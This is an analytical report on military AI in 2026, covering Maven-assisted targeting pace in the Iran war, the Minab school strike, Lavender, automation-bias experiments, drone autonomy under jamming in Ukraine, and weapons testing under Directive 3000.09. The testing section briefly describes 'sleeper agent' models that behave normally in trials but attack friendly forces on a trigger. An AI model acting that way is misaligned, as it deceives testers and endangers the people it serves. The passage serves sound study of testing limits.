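Twenty is at least a plausible number. In CSET's 2024 account of the Army's exercises, a 20-person cell using Maven matched the 2,000-person cell of 2003. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people could give each target 48 hours of work, while 20 people could give it 29 minutes. The 2003 cell may never have worked at that pace, but at any pace it would have had 100 times as much time per target. The 20 people in the exercise also did all the other targeting work, so they could spend only part of their time checking.

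### What Central Command did with the time

The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military use over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose confirmed. The White House's total was more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). After the first day, the pace fell to an average of about 330 targets a day.

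General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before Admiral Cooper, says that gathering and analysing data limited the number of strikes in Afghanistan around 2010. Data analytics and later AI removed much of that limit, he says, and the command built a system that could attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that more data created a need for more people to review and approve targets, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect. But neither Kurilla nor the Pentagon has said how many reviewers the command added, or whether their number kept pace with the strikes.

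So a good part of the saved time went into more strikes, though AI's share of the increase is harder to judge. Cooper called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, so the United States could already strike about half as hard with far less automation. If a targeting cell needs a hundredth of the people and the force strikes twice as many targets, most of the saved labour has gone into cutting staff. This is only a rough indication, because the staffing figure comes from an exercise and the strike figure from a war.

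By July the command had time to spare. Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A force in that position could examine each remaining target at length. It could also loosen its criteria for targets to keep up the pace, and nothing on the public record rules out either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He called the time operators have for review "exceedingly small" but gave no figure.

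Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works on AI, disputes that picture in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He considers it a misunderstanding that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review, because analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers examine the target and a commander decides. His account is consistent with the arithmetic, since a check could have taken some minutes even on the first day if the command had 20 reviewers. However, Fecteau also worries that reviewers increasingly confirm the model's reasoning when they should challenge it. That can happen in a half-hour review as easily as in a 20-second one.

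### The school at Minab

An American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, about 120 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

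The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November, so almost everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They agree that the intelligence was old. The school had once been part of a military base. Officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarizes.

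A letter of 13 July from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) describes further reported failures. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. The system also contained warnings that the intelligence was dated, which staff reportedly ignored for "expediency".

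AI's part in the strike remains unsettled. In March, officials told the New York Times that the strike was human error and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September, Bloomberg reported that the internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, notes that Bloomberg relied on officials involved in the unreleased review, and lists staff cuts among the causes. That article's headline goes further than the evidence, because no published inquiry attributes the strike to AI, and in the leaked findings, reliance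 on it is one of several contributing failures.

Whatever AI contributed, a lack of time that morning is a poor explanation, because a school doesn't move and the administration had planned the attack for weeks. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day for four weeks could have spent almost four and a half hours on each of the first day's 1,000 targets. If they were short of time, their superiors had caused the shortage. Amoroso and colleagues call this kind of shortage induced. One possible cause, given in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, is that officials reportedly added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

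More hours would have helped only a reviewer who looked in the right place. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed a school on the base. But a reviewer who had only the old file and did not compare recent images with earlier ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Human review had already caught the mistake in 2019, seven years before the strike, and better software might have passed the analyst's remark to the people who needed it. The Decoder reports that the military expects AI to close gaps of this sort, and Maven already joins separate databases elsewhere, so a wider scope for AI could have improved human review in this case.

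If the reports are right, the ignored warnings are a different kind of failure, because somebody had the information and went ahead. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up the same error. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so the companies that make the tools don't provide them.

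### Twenty seconds a name

Israel's Lavender system is the usual example of nominal human review. One of +972 Magazine's sources reported that review took 20 seconds a name. At that rate, a single reviewer could get through 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If 10 percent of those names were wrong and the reviewer checked only each person's sex, close to 144 wrong names would pass.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

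Other outsiders are divided. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, draw on a later Washington Post investigation and think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the problem to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept before a strike.

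This large disagreement about the cause matters for the remedy. If the problem was that reviewers had only 20 seconds, more reviewers or fewer names would help. If commanders had decided that a fairly weak match was enough, a reviewer with an hour would still have approved the weak matches. Both explanations could be true of different units or months. Records of how long reviews took would help settle the question, but neither the sources nor the army has released any.

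### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

A reviewer with enough time can still trust the software too much or too little. *Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, leads people to reject a machine that is right, sometimes even after seeing evidence that it does better than the alternatives. Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion, arguing that the crew rejected correct output from Aegis. Other accounts suggest that the crew misread the data more than they distrusted it.

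Experiments can measure both errors because the researchers know the right answer. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and the cities of China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's from the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In each of the ten rounds, they gave an answer, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst (except in a control condition), and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

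In the full sample, people changed their answers more often when they thought the adviser was well tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern that resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overrate what they know. A force that plans to give its reviewers a short course could therefore make them more prone to automation bias.

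Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for errors in the easier rounds, where participants could see all three features and so check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
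| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging the value of human review. Wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve and members of the public more than one time in six. The 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public) do not overlap.

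Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the rejection figures in the last row are probably too high. They count a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch, and they seem to include participants whose first answer was already right. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520, with AI advice. The cadets' percentages are based on a total of 516, so the study does not appear to have excluded rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

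Training may explain why the cadets were better at resisting bad advice. They take courses on AI and on military decisions, and 14 percent of them answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, against 0.3 percent of the original 9,000. They were also more responsive to a well-tested adviser, changing their answers 8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent for one still in testing. The matched public made almost no distinction (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Neither group cared much whether the advice came from a machine or a person.

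There are other explanations, though. West Point selects its students, and the cadets all attend an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. And a score of 52 percent in practice is hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused it.

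It is uncertain how far these results apply to a headquarters at war. The cadets took a 12-minute survey with only a little course credit at stake. They also gave an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box from the start. Because of that difference, the experiment probably overstates how well human review works. A simple safeguard would be to have reviewers judge a sample of images before the software shows its label. The study also measured only cases where people accepted wrong advice. It could not measure cases where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, which is the risk with agents that decide what a commander sees.

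Encouragingly, the cadets resisted most of the wrong advice even with ten seconds or less for each aircraft, because everything they needed was in the picture. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell a tractor from a tank, but it is far too little to check why software connects a man with a militant group, or whether a building still belongs to the navy. Requiring the same minimum review time for every target would therefore be too strict for some and far too lax for others.

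Reviewers can become less careful as software becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Patriot crews who had learned to trust their computer behaved in much the same way. Suppose that software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and a wary reviewer catches nine of the mistakes, so one gets through. An improved version is wrong in only two cases, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches one. One mistake still gets through, so the strikes are no safer than before.

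### Counting rejections

Oliverio reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped. This was apparently the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its witness list included Feldstein and speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a policy institute and a university. The +972 article on Lavender went into the record. Human Rights Watch had already warned in a June briefing for UN talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that AI was entering decisions about whom to attack and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

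Nobody from the Pentagon was on the witness list, and only the Pentagon could say how long American reviewers take. Congress seems to know little more than the public. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, who is confident that there is a human in the loop. He is very likely right, since nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that a person approves the strikes, including the people who think the approval is worthless.

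Knowing how often reviewers reject recommendations would help, but that figure would be misleading on its own. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, a rate of 2 percent. In the first, the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers found them all. In the second, it made 200 mistakes, and tired reviewers rejected 20 targets more or less at random, so they caught about four of the mistakes and let the other 196 through.

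The approval rate has to be read against the software's accuracy, which changes over time. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy was below 30 percent. If the software was right 60 percent of the time, reviewers who approved 950 of 1,000 detections would have passed at least 350 errors. Current models are presumably much better, and if a model is right 95 percent of the time, a careful reviewer might approve 950.

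Investigators would therefore need to know how many of the rejected recommendations, and how many of the approved ones, were wrong. Both are hard to find out in war. If a reviewer rejects a target, often nobody goes back to learn what it was. If a reviewer approves a wrong one, the mistake may be discovered only when the victims are as visible as they were at Minab. Lewis considers the check after the strike more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because without it a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

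A force could get some of the data without waiting for the results of real strikes. Airport-security managers add pictures of imaginary weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and record how many the screeners catch. A targeting staff could do the same in exercises by mixing a few false targets with the genuine ones, such as a school with a new wall, in a file that still lists the building as a barracks. The staff could then vary the pace to find how many targets an hour it takes before people stop noticing the false ones.

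Until some force publishes results of that kind, the claim that review has become thinner in American operations rests on strike rates, officials' leaks about Minab and reasonable inference from laboratory studies. There is also direct testimony about Israeli operations, but the Israeli army disputes it. Commanders describe their gains in targets and speed, which is enough to reject the idea that saved time goes mainly into closer scrutiny. But the evidence can't establish whether a headquarters' reviewers catch most errors or hardly any.

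## Jammed radio links and drone autonomy in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones, and both have built drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. A headquarters that reviews targets too quickly can slow down, but a drone pilot who has lost the radio link cannot approve or refuse anything, however much time there is.

### What jamming does

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone. The pilot watches live video from its camera and steers by radio until the drone hits something and explodes. According to CSIS, a strike takes three to six people, including someone who watches for jamming and a commander who decides on the attack.

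A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by broadcasting on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes portable jammers with a range of 200 or 300 metres, used to protect a valuable vehicle or gun, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones as well. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds in the link makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

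A portable jammer cuts the pilot's radio link during the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. If software can hold the drone on course for that long, the jammer no longer protects the target.

### Holding a target the pilot chose

*Terminal guidance* is software that flies a drone into a target the pilot has marked. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly noise is affecting the signal. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target and activates the lock, and the onboard computer flies the drone into it, even if it is a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. While the link lasts, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak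 spot.

Under Directive 3000.09 this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. The drone then steers itself, and the pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack. CSIS says the range of the lock has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 90 km/h, the pilot's last certain chance to call off the attack has therefore moved from 12 seconds before impact to 40, and sometimes to 80, which leaves more time afterwards for a soldier to surrender or a bus to pull up beside the target.

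CSIS puts the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without this kind of guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. At those rates, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it.

The numbers come from soldiers and companies, some of which sell the software, rather than from a controlled trial. Units may give the better drones to better pilots, and the higher rate may leave out drones that crashed before anyone could lock on to a target. The gain also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software would only about double their rate. Much of the software's value seems to come from replacing skill, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

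The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. If a part that cheap saved several drones per hit, an army would want it on nearly every drone. But the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The technology was new then and the share has probably risen since, but the low initial share is a reason to treat the advertised gains with some caution.

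Russia has gone further with at least one type of drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that originally cost about $300, has basic terminal guidance as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025. These claims rest largely on Russian media and Telegram channels, which have reason to praise Russian weapons, though Bondar also interviewed Ukrainian soldiers to check such sources.

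### From holding a target to searching for one

The Fourth Law treats terminal guidance as the first of five stages. Next the drone would drop a bomb by itself and return, then recognize targets, then navigate without GPS, and finally take off and land unaided. The company hopes that once the first three stages are in place, a pilot will only need to launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone will do the rest in radio silence.

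| What the drone does | Who picks the target | Category under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the pilot's steering until impact | Pilot | Not autonomous |
| Holds a target after the pilot locks on | Pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Marks possible targets and waits for the pilot to confirm one | Pilot, helped by software | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches an area and attacks a type of vehicle it recognizes | Software | Autonomous |
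| Does the same with no radio on board | Software, and nobody can call it back | Autonomous |

A drone that waits for confirmation may need little more than the checkbox that Altmann and Sauer described to attack without it. A module from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, already detects targets and locks on from a kilometre away. The company is working towards drones that can be sent to find and destroy targets within a set zone.

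Even a plain target lock can make it legally unclear whether a human or the machine chose the target. Suppose a drone locks on to a truck, which then drives under some trees. If a different truck comes out the other side and the software resumes the attack on it, the machine has chosen the target.

Reliable recognition is a harder technical problem. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees confuse the algorithms, which sometimes mistake glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic locks. His unit relies on AI-guided drones and he speaks well of them, which makes the admission more credible. Even a correct label would not settle whether an attack is lawful, since soldiers also drive the civilian cars and minivans that ZIR's model can recognize.

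Directive 3000.09 does not bind Ukraine, and Ukrainian law did not define an autonomous weapon when CSIS did its interviews. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that people make the decision to engage and that they want to automate nearly everything else. They were describing practice and intentions, and their government depends on Western support. Their account is also hard to reconcile with plans for drones that work in radio silence, since nobody can approve an attack after such a drone has left. People would still be making the decision to engage only if marking a point on the map counted as that decision.

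Pressure for more automation comes from a shortage of soldiers as well as from jamming. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Thomas (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister and longtime advocate of drones, called for an "Army of Robots" and said that drones now make 95 percent of battlefield strikes. But robots need not be autonomous. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, all remotely controlled.

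### A cable instead of a radio

A fibre-optic drone is a simpler way to defeat a jammer. As it flies, it unrolls a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Because there is no radio signal to jam, the pilot can see the target and steer the drone until impact.

Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The figure covers only one service, but that service has no obvious reason to exaggerate its use of cable. CEPA's article also describes fibre-optic drones as dominating the battlefield while commanders wait for better AI.

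When a force under heavy jamming had a way to keep its pilots connected, it chose to do so on a large scale. This is strong evidence that jamming does not have to lead to autonomy. The force probably made this choice because pilots still recognize targets better than cheap computers do, not out of any principle about human control, so the choice could change as the software improves.

A cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry and shortens its flight. Bondar cites avoiding these drawbacks as an advantage of the Molniya's software. Cable is also no use for a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres.

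Drones will still need human pilots in the near future. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, according to Bondar, and volunteer schools there have trained thousands of people in courses of two or three months. The million includes civilian jobs, but such a target suggests that the government doesn't expect drones to operate without people soon.

### The drone without a modem

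In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, could "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries a small Nvidia computer made for running AI models. It can apparently navigate by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground (Long War Journal, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*).

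V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile-phone networks, so an operator could have stayed connected to them. According to Bondar, those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link.

The missing modem is good physical evidence that nobody can steer the later drones after launch. It doesn't prove that they choose their own targets, because a missile flying to stored coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The evidence for target selection is the drone's computer, the recognition software it reportedly runs, and its behavior. In May 2025, a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But drones recovered over the next two months still had modems, so a person may have directed that attack. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in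 Ukraine* (2025) collects press reports of people injured at a market, which are better evidence of harm than of who or what picked the target.

Nearly all of this information comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but also wants tighter sanctions on Russia's electronics and more help from its allies. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* identifies Bondar as a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. But Ukrainian experts do not always play up Russian autonomy. When the maker of Russia's Lancet drone publicized a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

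Bondar's assessment has changed with the evidence. In March 2025 she told Nover that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. By April 2026 she judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. In a June paper, she and Matt Mande wrote both that no one had fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone and that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. These statements are compatible only if "true end-to-end" autonomy is a higher standard than full autonomy, such as the ability to work out how to achieve a goal. Directive 3000.09 sets a much lower standard, which even a crude drone that attacks the first truck-shaped object it finds would meet.

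### Kyiv, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said one jamming system over the city blocks satellite navigation and another cuts the radio link to remotely piloted drones. When a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers, loses its link, it normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but Beskrestnov said the drones in this attack followed a different program.

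Accounts of that program differ on whether the drones select targets. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that they relied on autonomous target acquisition. In *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian digest of a Financial Times report, Beskrestnov explains that a drone under that program simply strikes anywhere. The headline of *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) also describes the drones as striking wherever they happen to be. A drone that dives as soon as it loses its link has not selected a target. It may be just as dangerous for people in the city, but it would be evidence of indifference to where the bomb lands rather than of a machine gaining authority over targets.

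The scattered hits may have other explanations. Military analyst Rob Lee, quoted in the Financial Times, sees the more frequent strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Russia will take greater risks, so Russia may have chosen some of those places deliberately. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city to test and adjust its AI guidance. Beskrestnov also has an interest in the matter, since he used the same statement to argue that Ukraine needs more imported missiles to shoot down the drones.

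Whichever account is right, somebody in Russia decided in advance what a drone should do when its link failed, and could have programmed it to fly on to an empty field. When jamming cuts off the operator, the drone follows that earlier decision, and its programmers' attitude to civilian deaths affects that decision.

A useful comparison is Ukraine's long-range drones, which have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres deep. Some navigate by matching camera images to stored maps. Refineries don't move, so people can choose them as targets before launch. One operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against refineries, described receiving a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, and CSIS reported that people still mostly steered the final approach. Jamming led to drones that navigate with much less human help, but people still choose the targets.

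### How much authority has moved, and where else it might

A person probably still picks the target in most drone strikes in Ukraine, either over a radio or cable link or by locking the drone onto the target before the link fails. The V2U is the drone most likely to pick its own targets, and some Shaheds may do so after losing their links. If the Ukrainian account of either drone is right, Russia has given machines a decision that people used to make, in cases where a cable cannot reach or where Russia no longer wants to depend on a link.

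Armed forces that face little jamming have felt much less of this pressure. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US requirements from the early 2010s, when the military was focused on Iraq and Afghanistan and rarely faced jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies and performed badly in Ukraine. Skydio's next model resisted jamming better and could navigate without GPS, but Ukraine still uses it mainly for reconnaissance. Another American company, Shield AI, says its V-BAT drone passed a test against seven jammers. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its position, which Ukraine hit with rockets. Both companies want to sell drones, but neither needed to let its drone choose what to attack.

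A headquarters that uses Maven also faces very different pressure from the crew of a jammed FPV drone. Analysts and lawyers at the headquarters work far from the target, and they can still refuse a strike when a drone at the front loses its signal.

Ukraine's experience could still influence forces that have never been jammed, because they expect to be. CSIS urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises because Russia learns from every engagement and other states may copy what works. A force that prepares in peacetime has time to test cables, stronger radios and drones that abandon the attack when the link fails. It could also buy drones that search for targets on their own, which would then be available in its next war even if the enemy had no jammers.

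## Testing and certification as a brake and as a stepping stone

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that searches for its own targets has to pass tests before the US military puts it into service. People who expect AI to stay in support roles hope those tests will keep unreliable weapons out, while those who expect its role to grow think officials will cite each pass as a reason for giving AI a larger role.

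### What a certificate covers

Test and evaluation is the trials and analysis officials use to decide whether a system works well enough in stated conditions to be fielded. It includes verification, which checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification suits the job. The Patriot computer that misclassified a British Tornado as a missile in 2003 may well have matched its specification, but the specification was too broad for the job.

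Testers might certify that version 4 of a recognition model, viewing vehicles in daylight from below 1,000 metres, mistakes a bus for a tank less than once in 1,000 times. That result is not evidence of how version 5 will perform, or how version 4 will perform at dusk. With older equipment, engineers can often apply a test result to untested conditions, since a wing that holds under a heavy load will normally hold under a lighter one. They can't safely do the same with a learned model, which may give two nearly identical images different labels. Bad weather cut Maven's accuracy roughly in half in 2024, so an officer who knew only the overall accuracy figure would have trusted the system far too much in a snowstorm.

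An enemy can also create conditions that the tests did not cover. The Department of Defense directive calls for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can try only the tricks they think of. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system trained to give advice consistent with existing doctrine may do badly against irregular tactics, which are hard to anticipate in training data. They also describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but attack friendly forces when a particular trigger appears. Testing will not expose such a model unless a trial happens to include the trigger.

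Operators also complicate testing, because performance depends on them as well as on the software. Testers may try a targeting tool with rested specialists who have an hour for each case. Their results would be a poor guide to how a tired crew would perform with two minutes per case, even with the same software and weather.

### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can work out how high *p* could be before such a clean run became implausible, which by convention means a chance of less than 5 percent:

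(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, which is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system failed that often, it would get through all 3,000 trials without one only about one time in 20.

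| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one wrong target a day at the pace of the first day of the Iran war. Patriot needed a much lower rate in 2003, when even one mistake in 10,000 friendly flights would have been too many. Testers would have needed 30,000 trials without a mistake to rule out a higher rate.

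The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but in military tests they often aren't. A tester might take 3,000 images from 30 flights, 100 from each. If the model's mistakes depend mainly on the light, haze and terrain, it will tend to get all the images from one flight right or all of them wrong. The tester then has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and with 30 the formula gives a failure rate of 3/30, or 1 in 10.

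Running a model on 3,000 recorded images is cheap, but no one would fire 3,000 missiles to test a complete weapon. Testers fill most of the gap with simulation, which the directive requires whenever feasible. The result depends on how closely the simulated enemy resembles the real one.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns a senior research official to oversee the choice of thresholds. This flexibility is reasonable because a gun that fires at incoming missiles and a drone that hunts for trucks near a town should not have to meet the same standard. But unless the Pentagon publishes the threshold, outsiders who hear that a weapon passed cannot tell how often it might hit the wrong target.

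### What an update does to the evidence

If a developer releases version 5 after 3,000 clean trials of version 4, version 5 has, strictly speaking, had no trials. With conventional software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of the program and test that part. Retraining a neural network changes numbers throughout the model, so an update that improves its recognition of tanks in snow could make it worse at recognizing buses in sunshine. A team that updated its model every month would need about 100 new clean trials a day to keep the same assurance.

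The directive requires appropriate tests of any changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that could alter a system's operating state and so require retesting. The directive also requires proof that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data, because a force must be able to correct a dangerous fault or respond to a new decoy. But the more readily a system can be reprogrammed, the more often its old test results will go out of date.

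Testers can reuse some of the evidence from the previous version of a system by running it and the new version on the same recordings. If version 5 makes a mistake, either version 4 made one too or the versions disagreed. So if version 4 fails at most once in 1,000 cases and the two disagree at most once in 1,000, version 5 fails at most twice in 1,000. The comparison takes little work because nobody has to know the right answer for each image. But the guaranteed limit on failures rises with each update. After ten updates, each checked only against the version before it, the limit would be 11 failures in 1,000, even if each change had looked negligible. Testers have to return to fresh trials at some point, or at least compare each new version with the original.

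Repeated attempts can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a company develops 20 versions, each of which fails once in 1,000 trials on average, and gives each one 3,000 fresh trials. Each version has a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. An official who sees only that version's results will think it is better than the other 19.

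### The senior review

Besides ordinary testing, Directive 3000.09 requires a *senior review* of many autonomous weapons, which is the part most clearly designed as a brake. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three must approve it again. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for more instructions. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the data, the surroundings and the way units use the weapon.

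The review covers weapons that become autonomous through modification. This matters for systems such as the Altius drone because, as Just Security notes, only doctrine and policy keep some weapons capable of autonomous operation in a semi-autonomous role. An American commander who wanted to change such a weapon's role would generally need the senior officials' approval, even if the change was technically easy.

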